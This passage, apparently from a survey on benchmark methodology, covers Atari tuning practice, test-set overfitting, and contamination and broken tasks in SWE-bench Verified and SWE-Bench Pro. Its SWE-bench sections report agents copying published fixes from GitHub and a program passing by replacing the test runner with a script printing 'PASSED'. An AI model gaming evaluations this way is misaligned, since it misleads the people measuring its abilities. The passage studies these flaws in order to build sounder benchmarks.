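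In the other study, *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) used small control problems instead of Atari games. They ran four algorithms on six problems, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. They ran every hyperparameter setting 250 times in every environment, which gave them a reliable ranking, then drew small samples from these runs to simulate 10,000 papers.

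In the first simulation, each imaginary researcher tuned the algorithms separately for each environment. With three runs per setting, the researchers ranked the algorithms wrongly 54% of the time on Cliff World, 47% on Acrobot and only 7% on the pole problem. With 30 runs, they were still wrong 14% of the time on Cliff World and 22% on Acrobot.

Patterson and colleagues' alternative has four steps:

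1. Run every setting a few times in every environment.
2. Put the scores on a common scale.
3. Pick the one setting with the best average over all the environments.
4. Run that setting many more times.

With three runs per setting in the first step and 250 in the last, all 10,000 simulated papers had the algorithms in the correct overall order. The experiment took about 1,760 hours of computing, compared with 2,200 hours for separate tuning with ten runs. The algorithms scored lower than with separate tuning, some by almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one did worse than random play on Cliff World and the spacecraft problem. Those losses estimate how much of each score had depended on tuning for the particular environment.

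They also simulated the method that Bellemare and colleagues had proposed for Atari. In each simulated paper, they tuned the algorithms on two of the six environments, chosen at random, and reported results on all six. The ranking of the algorithms varied greatly depending on which two environments were chosen, even with 100 runs per setting.

This result is a problem for the split, because tuning on a few games keeps the others unseen but may make the ranking depend on which few the researcher picked. Patterson and colleagues' procedure gives a stable ranking, but it chooses the setting on the same environments it reports on, so it cannot show how the setting would do on a new one. Machado and colleagues had criticised choosing settings on the whole suite for that reason. Atari also offers a much larger base for tuning than two of six environments. Researchers could tune on 25 of the 57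 games and test on the other 32, which would reduce both problems but take far more computing.

### Why researchers kept using Atari

ALE had 2,295 citations by March 2022, according to *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022). VizDoom and DeepMind Lab, two collections of 3D environments, had 610 and 380. Procgen, a suite of generated levels, had 166, and Gym Retro, with about a thousand console games, had 119. ALE led partly because it was the oldest, but it also averaged roughly 240 citations per year since release, compared with about 70 for Procgen and 30 for Gym Retro. A paper that cites a benchmark may not have run it.

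Bellemare and colleagues expected researchers to move on once agents could play Atari games in general, suggesting the Commodore 64 next, then Nintendo's consoles and so on. Gym Retro offered a similar progression, but few researchers followed it.

Keeping the suite fixed had advantages. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits ALE with making DQN's success more convincing than a win on one hand-designed task, because the same algorithm learned many games through the same interface. The games came from commercial developers who had no stake in any learning method. Repeated use also exposed the determinism, the misleading time limits and an emulator bug that could leave Battle Zone running forever.

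The Atari suite had become small enough to overfit but was still too large for most researchers to run in full. In 2019, training one agent on one game took about a week on one graphics card, so training on 61 games took more than a year of computing. Of the 17 algorithms that Papers with Code listed with results on all 57 games, only one came from outside Google and DeepMind. Aitchison and colleagues collected scores for 116 algorithms and found that only 62 had results on at least 40 of the games. The other 54 were tested on fewer games, often ones the researchers had selected themselves.

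### Atari in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use different sets of games. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) uses all 57 and follows Machado and colleagues' recommendations. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) uses ten games that other researchers had grouped as especially challenging, with one list of settings and five runs per game. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the 26 games of the two-hour benchmark, whose selection other researchers have criticised.

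*Endpoint Replay* (2026) uses the five games of Atari-5, which Aitchison and colleagues chose to predict results on the full set of games, and adds seven more for variety. Six of these 12 games are among the seven that Mnih and colleagues used in 2013. All three games in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) also come from those seven. Variety matters less in that paper because it uses the games to study why parts of a network stop responding.

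The rules have become more uniform but still vary. Sticky actions with a probability of 0.25 are now common, though the study of unresponsive units turned them off in some runs. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) keeps them but holds each action for 16 frames instead of four, and reports the change. Readers can't safely compare its scores with those from the usual protocol.

Other researchers use Atari to check results from another benchmark or to create a new kind of test. Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran their main experiments on Procgen and used Atari-5 to check that their gains carried over to a different learning algorithm. *Physical Atari* (2026) is a platform where robots learn the games in real time, with the same settings for every game.

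*JAXtari* (2026) cites several studies in which agents with high Atari scores had learned to rely on particular visual cues, and often failed completely when someone simplified the game. Researchers have had trouble studying this because the original games are hard to alter, although Machado and colleagues added the console's built-in game modes and difficulty levels to ALE. JAXtari rewrites the games so that anyone can change them. A group could tune its agent on the original versions and test it once on altered ones. This would be a weaker test than the 50 unseen games of 2012, because most of the rules would stay the same, but designers would know far less about the altered games than they do about the standard 57.

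## How fixed test sets aged in image recognition, language and coding

Researchers tested agents on one set of Atari games for more than a decade, and some of their design choices suited those games better than other games. Researchers in image recognition, language and coding have also reused test sets for years, and some have measured the consequences more directly. A test set can age in four ways.

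The simplest way a test set ages is saturation, when the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. Contamination happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. Repeated tuning makes a test less informative more slowly, as researchers choose designs, paper after paper, by their scores on the same examples. Finally, a field can concentrate on so few datasets that nobody learns how its methods do on anything else, even if every published score is accurate.

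Harder tasks fix saturation. Fresh tasks from the same source fix contamination and repeated tuning, at least for a while, but not concentration. The main problems with the Atari games were repeated tuning and concentration. Contamination was hardly possible, because each network started from random values and learned only from playing.

### Rebuilding two image test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether repeated tuning had made CIFAR-10 and ImageNet less reliable as benchmarks. Both are collections of labelled photographs. Programs learn from one part of each collection, then name the objects in another. Researchers had competed on both for almost ten years and often chose their settings by looking at the test score. Recht and colleagues collected new test images, 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, from the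 same sources as the originals and gave human labellers the same instructions.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 83% to 72%. To find out why, Recht and colleagues split the change into three parts. Let $L$ be a model's error rate, $S$ and $S'$ the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ the populations of images behind them. The rise in error is

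$$L_{S'} - L_S = (L_D - L_S) + (L_{D'} - L_D) + (L_{S'} - L_{D'}).$$

The first term is the effect of tuning to the old test images. The second is positive if the new images come from a harder population. The third is random variation from sampling the new images, and with 10,000 of them it is at most about one percentage point.

Comparing the scores of many models can separate the first two terms, which a single model's score can't do. The later, better models lost the least accuracy on the new test sets, although their designs had been through more rounds of tuning and they should have lost the most if tuning had inflated the scores. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while the oldest kind of method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point of accuracy gained on the old test set went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 points for ImageNet.

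The ranking of the models also changed little. The top model on CIFAR-10 stayed first. On ImageNet, the top model dropped to third, the fourth-place model moved up to first, and the 64th-place model stayed 64th.

Recht and colleagues concluded that their new ImageNet test images were slightly harder than the originals. When they asked groups of workers to pick out the images that showed a given object, nearly everyone chose some images, while fewer people chose others. They built three versions of the test set from the same pool of photographs. Average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test set in the version with the most widely recognised images, and 12 points lower in the version meant to match the original. All the images in both versions had correct labels, so small decisions about which images to keep moved scores by as much as years of research had.

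The experiment cannot rule out that tuning raised all the scores by about the same amount, because the models would then have kept their order and later ones would not have lost more. Recht and colleagues point out that detecting this would require a second random sample from the original pool, which neither collection had.

### 120 competitions

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, splits each test set into a public and a private part, usually at random. Competitors see their public score after each entry, but only the private score decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 entries each.

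The competitions showed little overfitting. In 33 of the 34 scored by plain accuracy, a line fitted through all the entries showed close agreement between public and private scores. The exception had a split that was not properly random. Among the top tenth of entries in the four largest of these competitions, the gap between the two scores was at most about one point. Statistically significant gaps were more common than chance alone would produce, so there may have been some overfitting, but too little to change the overall conclusions.

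Large test sets explain only part of this. The competition with the most entries, 35,247, had a public test set of 249,344 examples. If those entries had been independent and each right half the time, the luckiest would have scored only about 0.4 percentage points above its true accuracy. But a speech-recognition contest had 24,263 entries and only 3,171 public examples, and its top entries still did slightly better on the private set than on the public one.

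### Why tuning did so little harm

The two studies found that reused test sets stay useful for longer than is commonly believed. Researchers have proposed three explanations, which could all be true.

Recht and colleagues suggest that the way researchers use a test set may limit overfitting to it. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt had designed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which gives a competitor a new score only when an entry clearly beats that competitor's previous best. Competitors therefore don't learn about small, accidental gains and can't build on them. A research field may work similarly, since people mostly copy methods that beat the record and ignore the rest.

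The second proposed explanation is that researchers were choosing among fewer distinct models than it seemed. Nearly all the image models had learned from the same training images by similar methods, and researchers discarded any that did badly on those images. This explanation fits Kaggle less well, because competitors there used many kinds of model.

Mania and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, offer a third. They found that ImageNet models' predictions agreed far more than their accuracy alone would suggest, and proved that this similarity limits overfitting. If two models give the same answer on 95% of the images, only the other 5% can make one look better by luck. Correlation between scores lowered the expected best of twenty harness variants in the same way.

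### Fewer datasets, more papers

Neither study could detect concentration, since both measured scores on one dataset at a time. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, instead counted which datasets researchers used. They took 26,691 papers from the Papers with Code website, sorted them into 133 research tasks, such as face recognition or translation, and measured how unevenly each task's papers were spread over its datasets. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If a task has $n$ datasets and $x_i$ is the number of uses of dataset $i$, with mean $\bar x$, then

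$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n(n-1)\bar x}.$$

The Gini coefficient, $G$, is 0 when papers use all the datasets equally and 1 when they all use the same one. For example, if 100 papers are divided 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 among five datasets, $G$ is 0.60, which was the median across tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all the uses they counted.

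Researchers often borrowed datasets made for other purposes. Only about 7.5% of papers on generating images used a dataset designed for that task. Language research was a partial exception, with more new datasets and a slower rise in the concentration of work on a few datasets.

Koch and colleagues think some concentration on a few benchmarks is healthy, because a field has to use a benchmark heavily to learn whether it is good. Their results end in 2020, before language-model agents, so they are evidence about how research fields behave, not about any current agent benchmark.

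### Language tests near their ceiling

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, name three well-known saturated tests for language models: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects; GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems; and HumanEval, which contains short programming exercises. They also cite an audit that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU's questions.

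Errors in a test lower the score at which it saturates. If every faulty MMLU question marked the correct answer as wrong, a model that knew everything would score about 93.5%. A model could score higher only by matching the test's wrong answers, either by luck or because it had seen them. The same reasoning applies to *SWE-bench Verified*, where more is known about the errors and about what models have memorized.

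### SWE-bench Verified

The original *SWE-bench* (2023) took its tasks from problem reports on 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix. It passes if its changes satisfy tests it cannot see, which are taken mostly from the real fix.

SWE-bench's tests were often unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people checking each one. OpenAI discarded the 68.3% in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault, and 500 of the rest became *SWE-bench Verified*. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set with the best publicly available harness, compared with 16% of the original. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

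By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI then had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults. Most often, the tests required a detail that the problem report did not mention. In one task, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair failed unless the agent happened to choose that name.

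OpenAI also tested for contamination by having GPT-5 prompt three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and varied its approach to draw out memorized material. All three models could reproduce the original repair, or details of the task word for word, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID. OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks affected.

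OpenAI stopped reporting scores on *SWE-bench Verified* and asked other developers to do the same, arguing that improvements increasingly depended on how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Among independent testers, Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed", and vals.ai has archived it as saturated, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). The top score on vals.ai was 97.0% in September 2026.

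That score is hard to reconcile with the audit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) puts the number of faulty tasks at about 82, or 16.4% of the full set. An agent that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. An agent that scored 97.0% failed only 15 tasks, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. Memory is one explanation. When GPT-5.2 solved a task that depended on an unmentioned setting called `edit_only`, its reasoning showed that it knew which later version of the software had introduced the setting. But newer models may also be better at guessing the names a project's developers would choose, and the reviewers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

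Other evidence also suggests contamination. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) cites a gap of nearly 20 points between *SWE-bench Verified* and newer tasks, chosen by date so that models could not have trained on them. That gap could reflect difficulty rather than contamination, since accuracy in the ImageNet experiment fell by more than ten points on images that were only slightly harder. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) summarises a more specific test, in which models recalled file locations in *SWE-bench* projects up to 76% of the time, compared with at most 53% for other projects.

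### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended *SWE-Bench Pro* as a replacement. Its public part had 731 longer tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and researchers found 200 broken tasks, and that engineers found 249 in a separate review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

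*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's makers then corrected 391 tasks and discarded 89, with 23 engineers spending 404 hours on the review. They also found that one leading model had copied the published solution from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of these, and the other 114 account for nearly 16 points of its score.

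The repaired benchmark was already saturated when it was released. Claude Opus 5, in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, solved 99.4% of its 642 tasks. The faults had made the best agents seem further from a perfect score than they were. Before the repairs, no agent configuration that the team tried had solved any of 18 tasks whose instructions were later fixed. All the leading systems now solve 15 of them.

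Dan and colleagues picked 51 hard tasks to separate the systems' scores, which range from 52.9% to 98.0% on this subset. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of these tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 30, although the two did equally well on the other 591. This selection is open to the same objection as Harbor-Index's, because a task qualified only if at least two of five model families had failed on it.

### Why agents may fare worse than image classifiers

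Agent benchmarks are much smaller than the test sets that held up through years of tuning. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 examples to protect against overfitting, while *SWE-bench Verified* has 500 and *Terminal-Bench 2.1* has 89. Luck added ten points to the best of twenty harness variants on 89 tasks, but would add about 4 on 500 tasks and 0.9 on 10,000. In Hu and Tang's experiments, selection on 16 items likewise inflated scores far more than selection on 256. The Kaggle evidence is weaker. Several competitions with large gaps had tiny test sets, but Roelofs and colleagues did not count these as overfitting because the gaps shrank among the very best entries.

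A second worry is that a harness can contain instructions for particular tasks, which an image classifier's settings cannot. STeP's procedures for WebArena show that this happens. For coding, the evidence is weak. In 2024, OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on a smaller version of *SWE-bench*, depending on the harness, but a better harness may be better on other tasks too. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses each. The gap between the best and worst harness was less than two points for two of the models and 7.5 points for the third. However, all three harnesses were general-purpose tools, and most scores were above 90%, which left little room for differences.

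Public solutions are the best-documented problem. ImageNet researchers trained models on a fixed set of images and by convention kept the test images out of it. Language models are trained on huge collections of web text and code, which can include the problem report, the fix and the discussion of both. An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. Besides the 114 lost passes, Dan and colleagues describe a separate repair of *SWE-Bench Pro*. After the benchmark's makers blocked such leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes.

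This kind of ageing may also change rankings more than tuning did on ImageNet. Companies collect different training data at different times, and some agents look for published answers more readily than others, so there is no reason to expect every score to rise equally.

### Maintaining, versioning and retiring a benchmark

San Joaquin and colleagues distinguish partial retirement, in which the makers repair or remove some of the tasks, from full retirement. Partial retirement may be enough when tasks have leaked or a few labels are wrong, but full retirement is usually needed when the skill being tested no longer matters. They advise makers to plan for retirement when they create a benchmark, to show the version number wherever its name appears, and to publish a report when they retire it. The report should give the reasons, suggest an alternative and explain how to read old scores. They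 also warn that companies have little reason to give up tests on which their models look good, and propose that governments or industry panels be able to retire a benchmark if its makers don't.

The main obstacle to frequent repairs is the cost of running every agent again. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* describes a way to reduce it by sorting changes to a task into three grades:

- a patch has no meaningful effect on scores, so old results stand;
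- a minor change affects only the grading, so the makers can regrade saved work;
- a major change alters what the agent sees or works with, so agents must attempt the task again.

Terminal-Bench also recommends testing each new task with a reference solution, which must pass, with an agent that does nothing, which must fail, and with an agent told to cheat. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successes, a fault that the do-nothing agent would have exposed.

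Dan and colleagues add rules drawn from their own repairs. They corrected instructions to match the tests but never changed a test to match an instruction, since that would change what the task measures. Before accepting a rewritten instruction, they had an engineer solve the task from the new text alone, without having seen the original. They also advise grading an agent's changes in a fresh copy of the system. Under the old procedure, a program could pass without doing any work by replacing the software that ran the tests with a script that printed "PASSED".

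None of these repairs removes solutions a model has already memorised. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their restrictions stop agents from looking up answers during a test but can't undo what the agents learned in training. OpenAI therefore favours tasks that experts write privately, though it admits this takes far more resources.

Terminal-Bench proposes dropping saturated tasks as new ones arrive. That saves money, but it can make differences look larger than they are. Suppose two agents solve 450 and 440 of 500 tasks, and both solve the same 300 easy ones. Dropping those 300 changes their scores from 90% and 88% to 75% and 70%. The gap grows from two points to five, although one agent still solves just ten more tasks than the other.

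Dan and colleagues would keep a saturated benchmark if its tasks are sound. Cheaper models still get distinguishable scores on it, and developers can use it to compare costs or notice when an update breaks something. That is reasonable for a company testing its own product, but a benchmark on which the best system fails four tasks out of 642 is of little use for ranking the strongest agents.

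## Can a few tasks stand in for many?

Repairing or replacing a benchmark means running every agent again, and the cost grows with the number of tasks. If agents that do well on some tasks also do well on most of the others, researchers could run a few tasks and predict the results on the rest, getting much of the breadth of a large suite for what a small one costs. Several teams have shown that such predictions can be accurate, but mostly for agents whose designers did not know which tasks would count.

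### Five Atari games for 57

Aitchison and colleagues looked for the five Atari games that best predict an algorithm's median score over the whole suite, using published results for 62 algorithms. Even on the usual scale from random play (0) to a human tester (100), scores differed between games by orders of magnitude, so the largest would have dominated any fit. They therefore replaced each score $z$ with $\log_{10}(1+z)$, counting scores below random play as zero. Their prediction $\hat M$ of the median comes from a weighted sum over the chosen set of games $I$:

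$$\log_{10}(1+\hat M) = \sum_{i \in I} c_i \log_{10}(1+z_i).$$

For any set of games, linear regression finds the weights $c_i$ that minimize the squared errors. The formula has no constant term, so it predicts zero for an agent that plays no better than random.

Aitchison and colleagues dropped one game, Surround, because too few algorithms had results on it. That left 56 games and about 3.8 million possible sets of five. They searched all of these in about an hour on a 12-core computer. For each set, they fitted the weights on nine-tenths of the algorithms, measured the error on the other tenth, and repeated this until every algorithm had been in that tenth once. They kept the set with the smallest error and called it Atari-5.

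| Games | R² | Typical error in the median |
|---|---|---|
| Name This Game | 0.864 | 27.4% |
| The same, plus Battle Zone and Phoenix | 0.976 | 13.7% |
| Atari-5: the same three, plus Double Dunk and Q*bert | 0.984 | 10.4% |
| Atari-10: Atari-5 and five more | 0.992 | 7.2% |
| The seven games of the first deep Q-network paper | 0.756 | 38.9% |

R² is the share of the variation between algorithms that the prediction accounts for. The seven games Mnih and colleagues used in 2013 predicted the median with a lower R² than Name This Game did alone. One reason is that some popular games barely distinguish between algorithms. Pong, for example, has a low maximum score that most algorithms reach, so it had almost no predictive power.

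A few games can represent many because scores on different games rise and fall together. Alien and Ms. Pacman, two maze games with similar rules, were the most strongly correlated pair. Scores on the Atari-5 games predicted scores on 17 individual games with an R² above 0.8. They were poor predictors for the games that are hardest to explore, where an agent must act for a long time before it earns any points and many algorithms do no better than random play. Aitchison and colleagues advise researchers who care about exploration to test agents on those games separately.

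### Improvements that a subset misses

A score based on part of a suite cannot register every improvement. If two algorithms score the same on every game except one outside the subset, the algorithm that does better on that game is better overall, but both get the same subset score. For example, an agent that learned to play Montezuma's Revenge, a hard exploration game, would get no credit for it on Atari-5, which doesn't include that game.

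Aitchison and colleagues therefore settled for a weaker guarantee, that an algorithm that does at least as well as another on every game never gets a lower subset score. A weighted sum meets this condition if no weight is negative. Skiing shows why the sign matters. Its scores have a correlation of -0.51 with those on Alien, and a regression might well give it a negative weight, since algorithms that do poorly at Skiing tend to do well on other games. If an agent then improved only at Skiing, its predicted median would fall. More flexible models, such as neural networks, could also reverse the order of two algorithms in this way.

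### How accurate the prediction is on new results

The error of about 10% is small compared with the differences between most of the algorithms. MuZero's true median was 2,041% of the human score, and Atari-5 predicted 2,091%. Rainbow's was 227%, and Atari-5 predicted 225%. But a 10% error is enough to change the order of algorithms with similar scores. IQN, another successor of DQN, had a median of 237%, slightly above Rainbow's, but Atari-5 predicted 215%, which ranked it below Rainbow.

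The R² of 0.984 is also probably a little optimistic, because it belongs to the best of 3.8 million candidate sets. Choosing the best of many favours lucky results, as it does with harness variants. Testing each set on algorithms left out of the fit does not remove this bias, because the search used those test errors to choose the best set. Some of the 62 entries are different configurations of the same algorithm, so the test group could contain near-copies of algorithms in the fit.

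To check Atari-5, Aitchison and colleagues applied it to a later paper's results for four algorithms. It underestimated all four medians, by 18.9% on average. They suspect that different game settings caused the error, because Rainbow scored only 147% in that paper. When they divided every score by Rainbow's, the average error for the other three fell to 6.7%. Atari-5 estimated nearly equal medians for C51 and IQN, 96% and 95%, although their true medians were 109% and 129%. It would still have supported the paper's main conclusion, that its new method beat those two but not Rainbow.

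A set of games that predicts the median may still be a poor choice for other purposes. *ARLBench* (2024), a benchmark for methods that tune an agent's settings automatically, used a similar search to find environments that represent how settings affect performance. It began with 21 environments, and the only Atari games among them were the five in Atari-5, so the search could not select any other Atari game, even one where settings affect performance differently. This could matter, because Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that the best settings vary a great deal between games.

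### When the choice of tasks decides the winner

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, argue that a method's success often depends on which tasks a field happens to have adopted. In one example, they ranked 55 models by their average score on every possible set of four tasks from SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners. When they compared the top three places instead of only the winner, almost 60 of the 70 sets gave different results.

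In the Long Range Arena, a suite for models that process long inputs, the overall winner did not come first on any of the five individual tasks examined. On offline Atari, where algorithms learn from recorded play, seven algorithms were ranked on each of 46 games, and each ranking was compared with the ranking by median. The average Kendall correlation was about 0.49. A Kendall correlation of $\tau$ means that a share $(\tau+1)/2$ of all pairs are in the same order in both rankings, which is about 75% here.

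These results don't contradict Atari-5. Aitchison and colleagues searched for the most predictive games and weighted them, while Dehghani and colleagues looked at what happens with any choice of tasks. The Atari algorithms also differed by factors of ten, while many of the 55 language models were variations on one design, and closely matched models change places easily. Finally, a ranking can be almost entirely right and still have the wrong winner. If two tests rank 25 agents with a Kendall correlation of 0.94, nine of the 300 pairs are in a different order, and one of those pairs could be the top two.

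### Middling tasks for language-model agents

Language-model agents pose an extra problem because a subset of tasks that suits one harness may not suit another. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, used results from 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations on *Terminal-Bench 2.0* and seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The paper proposes keeping only the tasks solved in 30% to 70% of past attempts.

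The reasoning comes from item response theory, the statistics of exam questions. If an agent has a probability $p$ of solving a task, the result gives information about its ability in proportion to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, 0.21 at 0.3 or 0.7, and less than 0.05 at 0.05. A task that nearly all agents fail or nearly all solve therefore gives little information about which agents are better.

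Ndzomga tested the rule on agents held out from task selection. Some tests held out a single agent, some held out every agent that used a particular harness, and some held out the agents that arrived last. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Agents' scores on the remaining tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.94 with their scores on the full benchmark, and the lowest was 0.87. With random selections of the same number of tasks, the correlation fell as low as 0.54. A procedure that added the most predictive task at each step overfitted the past agents, and its correlation fell as low as 0.56.

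The rule's advantage over random choice depended on the benchmark. On *Terminal-Bench*, 39 of the 89 tasks gave an average correlation of 0.980 whether they were chosen by the rule or at random, and the worst random draw reached 0.962. The random draw that fell to 0.54 was on Online Mind2Web, the set of browsing tasks, where success on one task barely predicts success on another.

Choosing the hardest tasks worked worst, with an average correlation of 0.64. Harbor-Index also consists of hard tasks, but its makers first removed broken ones.

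Predicted rankings stayed much more accurate than predicted scores when agents ran in an unfamiliar harness. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the R² of predicted scores fell from 0.90 for a single new agent to 0.65 for agents in an unfamiliar harness, while the rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. Ndzomga therefore recommends publishing rankings from the reduced set, not scores.

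Before the method can be used, five to ten agents must attempt every task, and lasting stability takes about fifteen. The method failed on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, because only four of the 65 tasks were of middling difficulty. When agents improve suddenly, middling tasks become easy and someone has to run the whole benchmark again.

### Computer use and other fields

In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten the testing of agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. They described each of 295 tasks in the OSWorld benchmark by how nine agents had done on it, then searched for 50 tasks whose mix of results resembled the full set's. To check the method, they left out one agent at a time, chose tasks using the other eight, and predicted the missing agent's score. The predicted and actual scores had a rank correlation of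 0.983, which for nine agents means that two adjacent agents swapped ranks. The 50 tasks took about 15% of the full set's running time.

The predicted scores were less reliable than the ranking. Their average error was 2.2 percentage points with 50 tasks, compared with 4.0 for random selections balanced by difficulty. But the error was 4.4 points with 49 tasks and 4.2 with 51, so the result at 50 looks like luck. On the newer OSWorld2, the same procedure needed 52 of 63 tasks to meet its standard, which saves very little.

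Both methods need past results. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, instead chose datasets by their content, such as size or typical patterns. One of their methods starts with an unusual dataset and keeps adding whichever is least like those already chosen. Among 112 collections of time series, such as sensor readings, the best method needed only five datasets to reach a rank correlation of 0.95. Random choice did nearly as well, with an average correlation of about 0.92 over subsets of two to 20 datasets, compared with about 0.95 for the best method. The gain was similar for language tasks. For recommender systems, which suggest films or products, no method beat random choice on this measure, probably because the descriptions of the datasets were little help in predicting which models would do well on them.

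Some agent suites can be shortened without carefully choosing which tasks to keep. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that 40 tasks, five for each of eight abilities, ranked 25 entries in nearly the same order as the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Any other subset of 40 with five tasks per ability preserved most of the order.

### Overlap between the part and the whole

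These correlations are inflated because the subset's tasks are also in the full set. Suppose all agents are equally good and their scores differ only by independent luck on each task. If $k$ of the $N$ tasks are in the subset, the correlation between the subset average and the full average is $\sqrt{k/N}$, even though neither average reflects differences in ability. This gives 0.66 for 39 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, 0.41 for 50 of 295 OSWorld tasks, and 0.91 for 52 of 63 OSWorld2 tasks. The OSWorld2 figure is not far below the 0.96 that Aggarwal and colleagues measured there.

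The results for *Terminal-Bench* and OSWorld are well above these values, so those subsets carry information about ability. A stricter test would compare each subset with only the remaining tasks. Even a perfect match with the full benchmark would not make the benchmark representative. In the variance formula, the error from having few environments depends on how the full set relates to the wider population, and a subset can't reduce it.

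### Once designers tune to the subset

In all of these studies, researchers chose the subset after the agents existed. The designers may have tuned their agents to the full benchmark, but they couldn't have tuned them to a subset nobody had picked yet. Once a subset becomes the official test, designers can tune their agents to it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. A benchmark score is useful while it correlates with ability, and optimising for the score weakens the correlation.

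An algorithm's score on Name This Game alone came close to its median over the suite without any adjustment. If a designer found a setting that doubled the score on that game and changed nothing else, the predicted median would roughly double, while the true median would barely move because it depends on the middle of 57 scores. The regression was accurate for past algorithms because whatever made them better at one game usually made them better at others. It cannot distinguish a general improvement from one that works only on the chosen games.

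Tuning agents to the subset distorts their ranking more when some teams gain more from it than others. If every team gained eight points, the order would stay the same. Suppose that agents' scores on the full suite have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the subset score differs from the full score by a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation between the two scores is $10/\sqrt{10^2+2^2}$, or 0.98. If teams then tune to the subset, and their gains have a standard deviation of 8 points and don't carry over to other tasks, the correlation falls to $10/\sqrt{10^2+2^2+8^2}$, or 0.77. Among the leading agents, whose full scores might have a standard deviation of only 3 points, it would fall from 0.83 to 0.34. The fall is smaller if some of the gains do carry over.

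A small subset also makes it easier to tune an agent to the test. With the computation needed for one run on 57 games, a designer can try eleven variants on five games, and luck will account for more of the best variant's score. *PACE* (2026) reduces the computation much further by predicting scores on four agent benchmarks from short test questions that involve no environment. Across 14 models, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual scores and put about 85% of pairs in the right order. The predictions are useful to a company checking its own model during development, but a public ranking based on them would be easy to exploit, since a company could train on similar questions without making its agents any better at acting. *PACE* also warns that, even without such training, its errors may grow for models unlike those it was fitted to.

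### Has anyone tested this directly?

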